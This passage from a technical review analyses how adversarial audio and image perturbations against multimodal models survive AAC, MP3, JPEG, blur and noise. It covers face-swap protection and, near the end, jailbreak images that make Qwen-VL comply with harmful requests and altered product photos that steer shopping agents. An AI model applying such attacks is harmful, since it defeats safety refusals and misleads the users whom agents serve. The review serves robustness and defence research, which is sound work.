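Here $h_M$ is the audio encoder of model $M$, $x_{\text{atk}}$ is the attacked recording, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original, and $\mathrm{AAC}_b$ is compression at bitrate $b$ followed by decoding. $R$ is 0 when AAC leaves the attacked recording's features unchanged and 1 when AAC moves them as far as the attack did, though not necessarily in the opposite direction.

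They measured $R$ for two models on banking speech and on the human-made music task. The table lists the results from most drift to least, with the retention for each. $R$ was the same at 96, 128 and 192 kbps to three decimal places.

| Model and carrier | AAC bitrate | $R$ | Success after AAC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 64 kbps | 0.141 | 2.0% | 2% |
| Qwen2-Audio, speech | 96 kbps | 0.103 | 2.0% | 2% |
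| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | 64 kbps | 0.093 | 54.0% | 66% |
| Qwen2-Audio, music | 64 kbps | 0.088 | 47.5% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | 96 kbps | 0.072 | 66.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, music | 64 kbps | 0.066 | 42.5% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio, music | 96 kbps | 0.060 | 82.5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, music | 96 kbps | 0.047 | 65.0% | 68% |

Roh and colleagues write that the attack works where $R$ is at most 0.09 and fails where it is higher. Qwen2.5-Omni on speech at 64 kbps is an exception in their own figures, with an $R$ of 0.093 and an attack success rate of 54%. Moving the limit to 0.10 would fit the table, but retention would then have to fall from 66% to 2% as $R$ rises from 0.093 to 0.103. They also state that Audio Flamingo 3 exceeds the limit on speech, but they did not measure its $R$ because they could not extract its features.

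Apart from Qwen2-Audio on speech, the ratio predicts little. For a given model and carrier, less drift goes with more success, as expected when the bitrate rises. This relationship does not hold consistently across models and carriers. On music at 96 kbps, Qwen2.5-Omni has less drift than Qwen2-Audio but also lower retention. For Qwen2.5-Omni at 64 kbps, music has less drift than speech but also lower retention.

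The size of $R$ also counts against the idea that AAC erases the attack. $R$ is 0.103, so the drift is only about a tenth as long as the attack's displacement. Even if AAC moved the features straight back towards the clean recording, about 90% of the displacement would remain. A small drift could still change one word of a PIN if the model were especially sensitive to its direction, but $R$ measures only its length. The drop in the probability of the target sentence would measure AAC's effect on the attack more directly.

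MP3 at 96 kbps did little harm to the same banking attacks, so knowing its $R$ would also help. If MP3 moved the features about as far as AAC did, the amount of drift could not explain why AAC was so much more damaging.

### More bits made little difference

If AAC were rounding the perturbation away, a higher bitrate should preserve more of it. On music, success did rise by 13 to 38 percentage points between 64 and 96 kbps, but the improvement nearly stopped above that. Doubling the bitrate to 192 kbps changed no result by more than two files, and English speech on Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 never recovered. The versions of the attack built on Mimi and DAC also levelled off at 96 kbps. From there upwards, all seven of Mimi's successes survived, and DAC's count stayed at four of seven.

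A rough calculation suggests that 96 kbps is plenty. Roh and colleagues saved their attacked files at 24,000 samples a second. If they encoded them in mono at that rate, each AAC frame of 1,024 coefficients had

$$\frac{96{,}000 \times 1{,}024}{24{,}000} = 4{,}096 \text{ bits}$$

or four bits per coefficient. Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error. The banking perturbations had about half the amplitude of the speech, so even one or two bits per coefficient should keep the error from swamping them. The encoder does not spread its bits evenly, and some go on scale factors, so individual bands could do much worse than this. Still, a near-total loss at this bitrate is surprising.

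The higher bitrate settings may also have had no effect. FFmpeg, a widely used free program for converting audio and video, has its own AAC encoder, which limits each channel to 6,144 bits per frame (*aacenc.c*, Debian source). That is 144 kbps for audio sampled at 24 kHz and 96 kbps at 16 kHz. If Roh and colleagues used this encoder on files already reduced to 16 kHz, their 96, 128 and 192 kbps settings would all have produced the same bitrate.

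This would explain why $R$ was identical at all three. But some success rates changed slightly, such as Qwen2-Audio's on music, which rose from 82.5% to 87.5%. Identical files should give identical replies unless the model's output has some randomness. A cap would explain why the results stopped improving, but not why they were already so poor at 96 kbps.

The failures on English speech therefore seem more likely to come from something that AAC, or the software around it, does at every bitrate. Roh and colleagues did not test for such a cause, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

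### Could AAC have shifted the sound in time?

Some adversarial recordings stop working if they start a few milliseconds late. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) took four recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method against the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They added 0 to 800 samples of silence (at most 50 ms) at the start and changed nothing else. For each offset, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn the transcript into the target phrase (the edit distance).

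With no added silence, the edit distance was zero. Adding silence raised it to as much as 30, for targets of 22 to 51 characters. It dropped again at 320 and 640 samples because DeepSpeech divides sound into 50 steps a second, each 320 samples long. The perturbations had been fitted to one grouping of samples into steps, and only a shift by a whole number of steps preserves that grouping.

Dörr and colleagues saw the same periodic pattern in recordings that Qin and colleagues had made for another recogniser, Lingvo, but the period was 512 samples, matching Lingvo's step length. The recordings designed mainly to withstand room echoes held up well when shifted, better than those designed with more emphasis on being inaudible. An echo is a delayed copy of the sound, so training with echoes probably makes a perturbation more robust to delays.

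Training directly on delays worked even better. Dörr and colleagues added a random amount of silence at each optimisation step, which is EoT with time shifts as the channels. Three of the four new recordings produced the exact target at every offset, and the fourth was never off by more than one character.

A newer recogniser shows a similar weakness, though there is much less evidence for it. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played attacked recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop. A recording optimised with random time shifts worked in four of ten playbacks, compared with one of ten for a recording optimised without them.

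AAC can introduce this kind of shift. Apple's 2009 technical note *AAC Audio* explains that an encoder has to add some silence before the sound to encode its beginning correctly. Most early encoders added 2,112 samples. MP4 files can store this number, but raw AAC files, in a format called ADTS, have no field for it, so a player has to assume a value and trim that many samples. If it trims too few, the audio plays late.

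*aacdec* (Lynne, 2023), a message to FFmpeg's developers about a proposed correction, reports that when FFmpeg decoded raw AAC files, a delay remained of 1,024 samples for files made by FFmpeg's own encoder, 2,048 for the fdk-aac encoder and 2,112 for Apple's. At 24,000 samples a second, these delays are about 43, 85 and 88 ms, none of which is a whole number of DeepSpeech's 20 ms steps. FFmpeg already trimmed MP4 files by the amount each file specified.

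Training through Opus would not have prepared a perturbation for this kind of delay. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026), a study of programs that mark when each word in a recording starts and stops, measured how much several codecs delayed telephone-quality speech. Opus delayed it by only 0.125 ms, while MP3 delayed it by 138 ms because FFmpeg did not trim the delay at the study's 8 kHz sampling rate.

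Given the MP3 figure, the time-shift hypothesis works only if the MP3 files in Roh and colleagues' tests were aligned and the AAC files were not. If the MP3 files were also delayed, their perturbations survived the delay, and a delay is unlikely to have destroyed the perturbations in the AAC files. The two sets of files may have differed in this way, but the paper does not name the AAC encoder, the file format or any step that realigned the sound.

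Two other results count against a large uncorrected delay. The same delay should have affected every carrier, yet on Qwen2-Audio most of the music attacks survived, as did most of the few Mandarin attacks that had worked. And if Roh and colleagues compared the audio encoder's features moment by moment, a delay of 43 ms or more would have matched each sound with a different one, which should have made $R$ much larger than 0.1. Averaging the features over time first would have hidden the delay, and a delay much shorter than the encoder's time step might also have left $R$ small. A large uncorrected delay is therefore possible but not the most natural explanation.

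### Resampling and lost frequencies

Converting a file to AAC sometimes also changes its sampling rate. Lowering the rate removes high frequencies, and the filters used in the conversion can slightly alter the remaining waveform. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) tested a different kind of attack, using 23 requests, on two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. Reducing the sound to 8,000 samples a second lowered the attack's success rate more than any codec setting did, from 87% to 13% on the smaller model and from 78% to 17% on the larger.

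In the same experiment, MP3 weakened the attack more than AAC did, reversing the earlier order. At 128 kbps, the attack succeeded 65% to 70% of the time after AAC but only 26% to 35% after MP3. For both models, the success rate after MP3 was only slightly lower at 32 kbps than at 128, so MP3 did most of its damage here even at the higher bitrate. AAC is evidently not always the harsher codec, and details of the attack or the conversion can matter more than which codec is used.

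AAC encoders may also discard high frequencies without changing the sampling rate. According to its documentation, FFmpeg adjusts its cut-off frequency automatically at low bitrates unless the user sets one. This could contribute to the losses on music at 64 kbps, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between speech and music carriers, because the perturbations on both had nearly the same share of energy above 4 kHz. It also doesn't explain why English speech did no better at 192 kbps, where there is little need to remove high frequencies.

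Perceptual noise substitution, which Debian's copy of the code switches on by default, may also contribute. When a band sounds like noise, the encoder stores only its energy, and the decoder fills the band with random noise of the same energy. A perturbation there would lose its pattern, as it does in a band that Opus fills with copied coefficients. Because this substitution depends on the carrier, it might help explain the difference between speech and music, but it normally matters most at low bitrates.

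### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Testing for a delay would require no new attacks. *Where Words Begin and End* used a suitable method, which slides the decoded sound along the original until the two match best, then measures the lag and removes it. After this correction, no lag remained in any of its 1,344 recordings. If the same correction to the AAC files restored the attacks on English speech, the delay would be responsible for the failures. Adding the measured lag to uncompressed files would be a second check, since the attacks should then fail without any compression.

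If alignment made no difference, the next step would be to test the other parts of the conversion one at a time: the change of sampling rate, a filter at the encoder's actual cut-off, and AAC with noise substitution switched off. Repeating the test with a second AAC encoder would show whether the failures come from the format or from one encoder. AAC's bit allocation would become the leading explanation only if the failures persisted through all of these tests. Encoding English speech, Mandarin speech and music with the same measured error in each frequency band would then show whether the carrier matters for any reason beyond how accurately AAC reproduces it.

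## Thirty image transformations tested against one another

Roh and colleagues trained on one codec and tested on two others, which is too few to show which kinds of channel transfer to which. Yao and colleagues, working with photographs, optimised perturbations for each of thirty transformations separately, then tested every one against all thirty.

Their perturbations protect people from face swapping, in which a program takes the identity from a source photograph and puts it on another person's face. Someone who posts a photograph can first add a perturbation that spoils any later swap. If $F$ is the face-swapping model and $L$ measures the distance between two pictures, the perturbation $\delta$ solves

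$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(x)\big)$$

This is an ordinary attack with the roles reversed. The protector publishes the photograph once, and whoever wants the swap can choose a transformation afterwards. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that the perturbation then can't adapt to new ways of removing it. The protector also can't recall a photograph that someone has already downloaded, whereas an attacker who fails can try again.

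### How to read the matrix

Yao and colleagues scored each result by identity similarity. A face-recognition network turns a face into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists for the swapped face and the source person. A low score means the swap lost the person's identity, so the perturbation worked. Unprotected photographs score about 0.52 rather than 1 because the face swapper loses some likeness by itself.

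The thirty transformations are six kinds of noise, five colour-space changes, four blurs, seven "stylisations" such as brightness and hue, three kinds of compression including JPEG, and five geometric changes such as cropping and mirroring. Each has nine strengths. Yao and colleagues ran EoT on one transformation at a time, let each pixel change by up to 5% of its range, and tested the results on 1,000 pairs of faces with the face swapper SimSwap.

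In the matrix, each row is a training transformation and each column is a test transformation. A row of low scores means that training on that transformation protects against many others. A column of high scores means that perturbations trained on other transformations rarely survive that one. Some transformations ruin the swap even without a perturbation. Turning the photograph upside down, for example, gives a score of 0.07, so a low score in that column is not evidence that the perturbation worked.

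### Blur transfers to noise, but noise does not transfer to blur

| Trained on | Tested on | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Noise | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Noise | Blur | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Box blur | Blur, noise and colour changes | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Left-right mirroring | Other transformations | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Hue | All transformations (average) | 0.47 |

Unprotected photographs scored 0.53 to 0.55 after blurring, so the noise-trained perturbations had almost no effect on blurred images. Training on box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, worked much better. Motion blur and Gaussian blur also transferred well to most other categories. Seven transformations transferred badly, with scores above 0.45 in most columns: median blur, hue, solarising, sharpening, swirling and both kinds of mirroring.

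JPEG was one of the hardest transformations to survive without training on it. Most scores in its column are above 0.5, so most perturbations trained on something else gave little or no protection after JPEG. The other two kinds of compression, one based on the Fourier transform and one that reduces numerical precision, were clearly easier to survive. Training on JPEG probably gave moderate protection against other transformations, since Yao and colleagues list it neither among those that transferred well nor among the seven that transferred badly.

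### A low-pass explanation

Yao and colleagues say that some transformations "encode generalizable vulnerability patterns", but don't explain why blur would be one of them. It probably is one because it is a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and removes fine ones. A perturbation that works after blurring must therefore consist mainly of coarse patterns. Adding noise leaves those patterns in place, so the perturbation should survive noise too. A perturbation trained to survive noise can use fine patterns, which blur removes.

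The gradients point the same way. Blurring multiplies each frequency $f$ in the picture by a factor $k(f)$, which is near 1 for coarse patterns and near 0 for fine ones. Write this operation as a symmetric matrix $B$ and the added noise as $n$. The gradients with respect to the perturbation are then

$$\nabla_\delta L\big(B(x+\delta)\big) = B\,\nabla L \qquad \text{(blur)}$$

$$\nabla_\delta L\big(x+\delta+n\big) = \nabla L \qquad \text{(noise)}$$

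where $\nabla L$ is the gradient at the picture that reaches the model. With blur, the gradient passes through the filter as well, so the optimiser gets almost no signal to add fine patterns. Noise applies no such filter.

This account is an inference from the matrix, but *BlurGuard* tests it more directly. Kim and colleagues protect pictures from AI editing by blurring the perturbation while they optimise it, without including any cleaning method in the optimisation. They then try seven ways of removing the perturbation, including JPEG and denoising with diffusion models, and count the worst result for each picture. The score measures how much edits of protected pictures differ from edits of unprotected ones, so higher is better. Without blur, the score was 65.9. A fixed light blur raised it to 79.7, and a stronger fixed blur raised it to 94.0. Choosing the strength separately for each region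 raised it to 107.9.

The full method kept 92.9% of its original score after cleaning, compared with 38.5% to 48.4% for four earlier methods. But its original score was 116.2, against 189.0 to 255.6 for the others. After cleaning, it scored 107.9 and the best earlier method scored 98.3, a much smaller gap than the one between the percentages kept.

Using low frequencies helps less against JPEG than against resizing. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) protected pictures from the image editor FLUX.2 and added Kim and colleagues' blurring to their own method. They divided the success rate of edits on protected pictures by the rate on unprotected pictures after the same transformation, so 1 means no protection. With changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, blurring the perturbation cut this ratio from 0.91 to 0.09 after resizing, but only from 0.94 to 0.87 after JPEG.

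Resizing is close to a pure low-pass filter, whereas JPEG rounds coarse patterns as well as fine ones. *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports that JPEG at quality 50 preserves at least 95% of the energy in the lowest frequencies and 56.5% in the highest, but even a low-frequency perturbation can be too faint to survive the rounding.

Frequency alone doesn't explain two other parts of the matrix. Median blur removes fine detail, yet it was a poor transformation to train on. Each output pixel copies one input pixel, the one with the middle value in its neighbourhood, so the gradient reaches only that pixel and may be too patchy to build a coarse pattern. Mirroring is even harder to explain this way, because it leaves the balance of coarse and fine detail unchanged. Perturbations trained on other transformations still did badly after mirroring, probably because they depended on where their patterns lay on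 the face. The speech attacks that failed after a few milliseconds of added silence had a similar weakness.

### Learning which transformations to train on

EoT normally draws transformations uniformly, so it trains on hue as often as on box blur. Yao and colleagues' alternative is Expectation Over Learned distribution of Transformation (EOLT). A small neural network takes the photograph as input and gives a probability for every combination of transformation and strength. They train this network by trial and error:

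1. Draw ten sets of six transformations using the network's current probabilities.
2. Take one gradient step through each set, which gives ten slightly perturbed copies of the photograph.
3. Apply every transformation in a validation set to each copy, run the face swapper, and measure how far the results are from an unprotected swap. The average squared distance is the copy's reward.
4. Make the sets with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

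If $r_j$ is the reward for set $j$, $\bar r$ is the average reward and $p_j$ is the probability of drawing that set, the last step adjusts the network to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}(r_j-\bar r)\log p_j$$

This method, called REINFORCE, needs only the value of each reward, so the validation transformations don't have to be differentiable. Capping the probability of any single combination at one sixth stops the network from settling on a few. An otherwise ordinary 150-step EoT optimisation then uses the trained network's probabilities.

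In one run with nine training transformations, the network gave the most weight to Gaussian blur and uniform noise, and almost none to hue and solarising. These weights broadly agree with the matrix, although the network learned them from rewards alone.

Yao and colleagues first used all thirty transformations for training, validation and testing. They compared EOLT with uniform EoT and with PGD, which here means optimising the perturbation with no transformation at all. These are the identity similarities, where lower is better:

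| Category | No perturbation | PGD | Uniform EoT | EOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.503 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.260 |
| Colour space | 0.513 | 0.312 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| Blur | 0.551 | 0.526 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| Stylisation | 0.485 | 0.306 | 0.317 | 0.214 |
| Compression | 0.498 | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.241 |
| Geometric | 0.441 | 0.366 | 0.299 | 0.261 |
| All thirty | 0.496 | 0.364 | 0.328 | 0.242 |

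Uniform EoT was much better than PGD on blur and moderately better on compression and geometric changes, but slightly worse on the rest. EOLT was better in every category.

### Tests on unseen transformations

Two further experiments held some transformations out of training. The first split each category across the training, validation and test sets. Box blur, for example, was used for training, median blur for validation and Gaussian blur for testing. The second assigned each category to a single set: blur and stylisation to training, noise and geometric changes to validation, and colour-space changes and compression to testing.

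The table gives identity similarity after the test transformations and with no transformation. The last column adapts retention to this measure. It is the drop in similarity that the perturbation causes after the test transformations, divided by the drop it causes with no transformation.

| Experiment | Method | No transformation | Test transformations | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared categories | No perturbation | 0.540 | 0.518 | |
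| | PGD | 0.191 | 0.393 | 36% |
| | Uniform EoT | 0.353 | 0.380 | 74% |
| | EOLT | 0.187 | 0.281 | 67% |
| Separate categories | No perturbation | 0.540 | 0.507 | |
| | PGD | 0.191 | 0.335 | 49% |
| | Uniform EoT | 0.342 | 0.364 | 72% |
| | EOLT | 0.226 | 0.280 | 72% |

With separate categories, uniform EoT did worse than PGD, so training on the wrong transformations was worse than training on none. The EoT perturbations were as durable as EOLT's, since both kept 72% of their effect, while PGD's kept 49%. But they were weaker than PGD's even with no transformation, scoring 0.342 against 0.191. EOLT's advantage over uniform EoT on unseen transformations therefore came from stronger perturbations rather than more durable ones.

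The matrix suggests why uniform EoT produced weak perturbations. Four of the eleven blurs and stylisations in the training set are on the list of poor transformations to train on: median blur, hue, solarising and sharpening. Uniform sampling drew one of these four more than a third of the time. Extra steps would not have helped, since in Yao and colleagues' tests uniform EoT stopped improving after about 50 steps, whereas EOLT improved until about 150.

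PGD's good result also depends on which categories were in the test. Without any training on transformations, it already did fairly well on colour changes (0.312) and compression (0.373). The average of these scores, weighted by the five colour changes and three kinds of compression, is 0.335, exactly its test score. PGD did much worse on blur (0.526), which was in the training set. Yao and colleagues report only one split of the categories into training and test sets, and a test on blur would have made PGD look far worse. The result shows that a badly chosen training distribution can do harm, but it doesn't show that uniform EoT is generally worse than PGD on new categories.

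Neither experiment provides much evidence about JPEG in particular, because JPEG was a training transformation in the first and only one of eight test transformations in the second. A perturbation could score well on average across those eight and still fail after JPEG.

### Did EOLT have an unfair advantage?

In the experiment with shared categories, EOLT and uniform EoT both optimised through the same twelve training transformations, but rewards from six validation transformations also influenced how EOLT made its perturbations. The test transformations were held out for both methods, but several of the validation transformations closely resembled them. For example, validation used median blur and Poisson noise, while testing used Gaussian blur and normal noise.

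A fairer comparison would let uniform EoT draw from both the training and validation transformations. Rewarding EOLT on the training transformations alone would also show how much it gains from adjusting the probabilities without using the validation transformations.

The experiment with all thirty transformations partly answers the objection, because both methods had access to the same set. EOLT still scored 0.086 lower than uniform EoT, compared with a lead on the unseen transformations of 0.099 with shared categories and 0.084 with separate ones. If the extra transformations were the main reason for EOLT's success, its lead should have been much smaller when uniform EoT had them too. They may account for some of the advantage with shared categories, but probably not most of it.

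EOLT also used a network trained in advance on 1,000 photographs, and the tests on unseen transformations reused those photographs. This advantage probably made little difference. When Yao and colleagues tried new photographs in the experiment with all thirty transformations, EOLT's average score was 0.238, compared with 0.242 on the training photographs.

### Channels as training data

These experiments treat transfer across channels like generalisation in machine learning, with the perturbation as the model and the channels as the training examples. A perturbation that works only on unprocessed files has overfitted to a single example. PGD's perturbations fit this description, scoring 0.191 on unprocessed photographs and 0.526 on blurred ones. Training on more channels makes overfitting less likely, but the same perturbation then has to work on all of them, which can make it weaker on unprocessed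 files.

Standard results on generalisation offer little help with a new kind of channel. Let $s(\delta,t)$ be the probability that perturbation $\delta$ succeeds after channel $t$, and let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of training and test channels. Then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P}\,[s(\delta,t)] - \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[s(\delta,t)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of channels. If $P$ and $Q$ have no channels in common, this distance is 1, and the formula allows anything from perfect transfer to total failure. Any reason to expect success must come from what the channels do to the perturbation.

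The matrix also shows that similarity between channels is not enough to predict transfer. Similarity is symmetric, but transfer between blur and noise works well in only one direction. A better predictor may be whether the training channel already removes whatever the test channel would remove. That would fit Roh and colleagues' finding that Opus-trained perturbations survived light but not heavy MP3 compression.

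The average also depends on which transformations are tested. Yao and colleagues weight all thirty equally, so the six kinds of noise together count six times as much as JPEG. But photographs on social media are far more likely to go through JPEG than to gain salt-and-pepper noise, so the perturbation with the best average might not be the best one for a photograph posted online.

### Other studies of protective perturbations

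Grebe and colleagues also tested EoT on held-out processing. At each step they optimised over the original picture and four transformed copies: a crop, a resize, a rotation and a JPEG. They then tried JPEG followed by resizing, which the optimisation had included only separately, and GrIDPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the picture and played no part in training. These are the ratios of edit success on protected pictures to edit success on unprotected ones, for two limits on the change to each pixel:

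| Processing | 8 levels, no EoT | 8 levels, EoT | 16 levels, no EoT | 16 levels, EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| JPEG, then resizing | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| GrIDPure | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The perturbation trained on JPEG and resizing separately also worked well when the two were applied together. Its protection against GrIDPure was much weaker and appeared only at the larger limit, where the perturbation visibly damages the picture. Transfer depends partly on the perturbation's strength, as it did with Roh and colleagues' recordings.

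*MetaCloak-JPEG* argues that EoT over blurring, cropping and flipping doesn't prepare a perturbation for JPEG. Yao and colleagues' matrix makes this plausible, but *MetaCloak-JPEG* doesn't test it directly. It uses just four pictures to compare its JPEG-trained perturbations with those of PhotoGuard, an earlier method that the paper describes as attacking an image encoder. A direct test would compare the same method with and without JPEG in the set of transformations.

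Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, held out user instructions to an image editor rather than image transformations. They optimised each picture over ten editing instructions and six system prompts (the editor's standing instructions), then tested it on new editing instructions. Like EOLT, their method adjusts how often it draws each training case, but it favours the cases on which the perturbation currently works worst, while EOLT favours those that help most on other transformations. The matrix gives a reason to prefer EOLT's rule for channels, because a transformation such as mirroring can be hard to survive but still poor for training.

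DiE-VL's training included resizing and JPEG at qualities down to 80, so its tests of those transformations are not held out. They do show that training on a transformation doesn't guarantee that the protection will survive it. Zhao and colleagues scored, from 0 to 10, how well each edit followed the instruction, and unprotected pictures scored about 9.4. On the editor Step1X-Edit, the protected pictures scored 1.30 with no compression and 2.10 after JPEG at quality 80. On Qwen-Image-Edit, the same pictures went from 2.00 to 6.52. Both editors process the picture with the same vision-language model, which DiE-VL attacks, so the rest of the editor must affect how much JPEG weakens the protection.

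Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, compared seven protection methods under JPEG, blur and two kinds of noise. They conclude that making a perturbation more robust "inevitably" makes it less disruptive before the image is transformed. On SimSwap, PGD changed the swapped picture most but kept 73% of its effect after the transformations. Disrupting had about three-quarters of PGD's effect and kept 99% of it.

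"Inevitably" is too strong, however. Another method, Anti-Forgery, was both less disruptive than PGD and slightly less robust. When Yao and colleagues trained EOLT on all thirty transformations, it did better than PGD both with and without transformations applied. Without them, EOLT scored 0.180 and PGD scored 0.191. This may be because PGD maximises the change to the whole picture, while the score measures only identity. Baek and colleagues found that damage to the picture and damage to identity often diverge.

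Their robustness measure can also overstate how well weak perturbations survive. It compares the swap from the transformed, protected photograph with an untransformed reference, so any damage from the transformation counts as protection. On SimSwap, the two methods that changed the swapped picture least had the highest robustness scores, both above 99%. Grebe and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each result with an unprotected photograph after the same transformation.

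## Attacks that were never trained on any transformation

Many recent attacks on models that take images or audio along with text include no codecs or other transformations in the optimisation, so any that are applied later are unseen. In Yao and colleagues' tests, perturbations made this way kept 36% to 49% of their effect on average over unseen transformations. An attack with an average in that range can still fail completely on JPEG, one of the transformations an image is most likely to undergo.

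### Pictures that survive noise and fail under JPEG

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, attacked Qwen-VL, an Alibaba model that answers questions about pictures. Their altered picture makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The optimisation makes a harmful reply more likely, and it also draws the model's attention away from the system prompt and towards the picture. One picture works with many different requests. They tested it on 100 requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench, next to an earlier attack that lacks the attention terms. These are the success rates:

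| Transformation | Earlier attack | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| Noise, 1% of the pixel range | 66% | 91% |
| Noise, 2% | 67% | 91% |
| Noise, 5% | 5% | 19% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Light blur | 8% | 9% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 7% | 10% |
| Cropping to 90% and enlarging again | 9% | 7% |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
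| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

The attention attack's retention was 99% after 2% noise (about 5 levels out of 255) and 7% after JPEG at quality 90, where few people would notice any damage. The perturbation may not have caused even that 7%. Li and colleagues give no rate for an unperturbed picture, but JPEG, blur, resizing and cropping each reduced both attacks to 10% or less, which looks like a floor. The attention terms added 31 points before any transformation and at most one after JPEG.

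The evidence is also narrower than 100 requests would suggest. The paper calculates its margins of error for 100 yes-or-no trials, but all the requests can share one picture, so each column may describe a single altered file. That might be why brightening lowered the attention attack's success rate by only 7 percentage points, while darkening by the same amount lowered it by 76.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes an attack on computer-use agents, which operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. In the paper's scenario, a seller alters a product photograph by at most 8 levels per pixel so that an agent shopping for someone else picks that product from a row of five. The optimisation increases the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the photograph, averaged over all five positions and a changing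 set of competing products. Seip and Hein tested the attack with 40 pictures on four models.

This is a form of Expectation over Transformation (EoT) that varies the photograph's surroundings without changing the photograph itself. Training over positions was necessary, since a comparison attack lost about 80% of its success rate without it, but it gave little protection against JPEG.

With no attack, the agents pick some products far more often than others, but on average they choose the target 20.8% of the time. Ordinary retention would count those choices as effects of the perturbation, so the table subtracts this rate before dividing. The figures are averages over the four models, using the prompt from the optimisation. The rows are ordered by the largest change that the transformation makes to any one pixel, from smallest to largest.

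| Transformation | Largest pixel change | Target chosen | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Noise, 1 level | 5 | 85.0% | 97% |
| Noise, 2 levels | 10 | 76.3% | 84% |
| Darkening by 15 levels | 15 | 84.6% | 96% |
| Noise, 4 levels | 20 | 38.9% | 27% |
| Noise, 8 levels | 40 | 23.0% | 3% |
| Light blur | 76 | 65.0% | 66% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89 | 28.0% | 11% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 101 | 22.6% | 3% |
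| Stronger blur | 167 | 25.2% | 7% |

At quality 75, the agents chose the target 22.6% of the time, barely more often than with no attack. This does not show that the attack partly survived, even though plain retention would be 26%.

Seip and Hein doubt that compression is a practical defence, partly because the transformations that work change some pixels by far more than the attacker is allowed to. But the largest change to a pixel is a poor measure of a transformation's severity. Light blur changed some pixels by 76 levels and left two-thirds of the attack's effect, while noise that never exceeded about 20 levels left a quarter. Websites also routinely save photographs at quality 75 to 90, whereas Seip and Hein kept their files in the lossless PNG format.

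Their other reason is stronger. When they included a differentiable approximation of JPEG at quality 75 in the optimisation, the agents chose the target 41.3% of the time after real JPEG at that quality. That is about 31% of the original attack's effect, up from 3%. The gain ranged from 10 points on GLM-4.6V to 32 on Qwen3-VL. The test used the same quality as the training, so it doesn't show how these photographs would do at another quality or in another format.

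### Why noise is a poor guide to compression

Suppose a model's score is roughly a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights $w$, so that a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$. Noise adds a random picture $n$. A channel that weakens or deletes some of the patterns in the perturbation can be written as a matrix $K$. The shift then becomes

$$w^\top\delta + w^\top n \quad \text{(noise)} \qquad\qquad w^\top K\delta \quad \text{(removal)}$$

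Noise adds a second term without changing the attacker's, whereas removal takes away part of the shift itself. The added term is as likely to help the attack as to hurt it, and by Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic it stays small because random changes mostly cancel. It seriously weakens the attack only when the noise is large enough to make the two terms comparable. In Seip and Hein's tests, the noise reached that level somewhere between a quarter and a half of the attacker's pixel limit.

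JPEG's rounding deletes some adversarial changes and exaggerates others. Deletion probably matters more, because Dziugaite and colleagues' images stayed adversarial when they shuffled JPEG's changes into noise of the same size.

Neither of the newer studies matched the strength of its noise to that of its JPEG compression in this way. Part of the contrast in Seip and Hein's table may therefore arise because their two weakest noise levels distorted the images less than JPEG compression at quality 90.

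*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* found that training on noise, by averaging gradients over noisy copies, helped adversarial images survive JPEG. The averaging changes which perturbation the optimiser finds. A perturbation found without it that happens to withstand a little noise may still consist largely of detail that JPEG deletes.

### Do larger perturbations survive better?

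JPEG's rounding gives a reason to expect larger perturbations to survive compression better. In the standard table at quality 90, the rounding step for brightness coefficients ranges from 2 for coarse patterns to 24 for the finest. If a perturbation randomly moves every red, green and blue value up or down by 8 levels, it changes a typical brightness coefficient by about 5. Where the picture has no texture of its own, rounding removes a change of that size in 36 of the 64 coefficients. If the perturbation is 16 levels, rounding removes the typical change in only 5 of the 64.

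Quality 75 is harsher and would delete the typical change in 50 of the 64 coefficients for a perturbation of 8 levels, and in 18 for one of 32 levels. The calculation ignores the structure of real perturbations and the texture in pictures, but it agrees with Seip and Hein's near-total loss at 8 levels and predicts that a perturbation four times as large should do much better.

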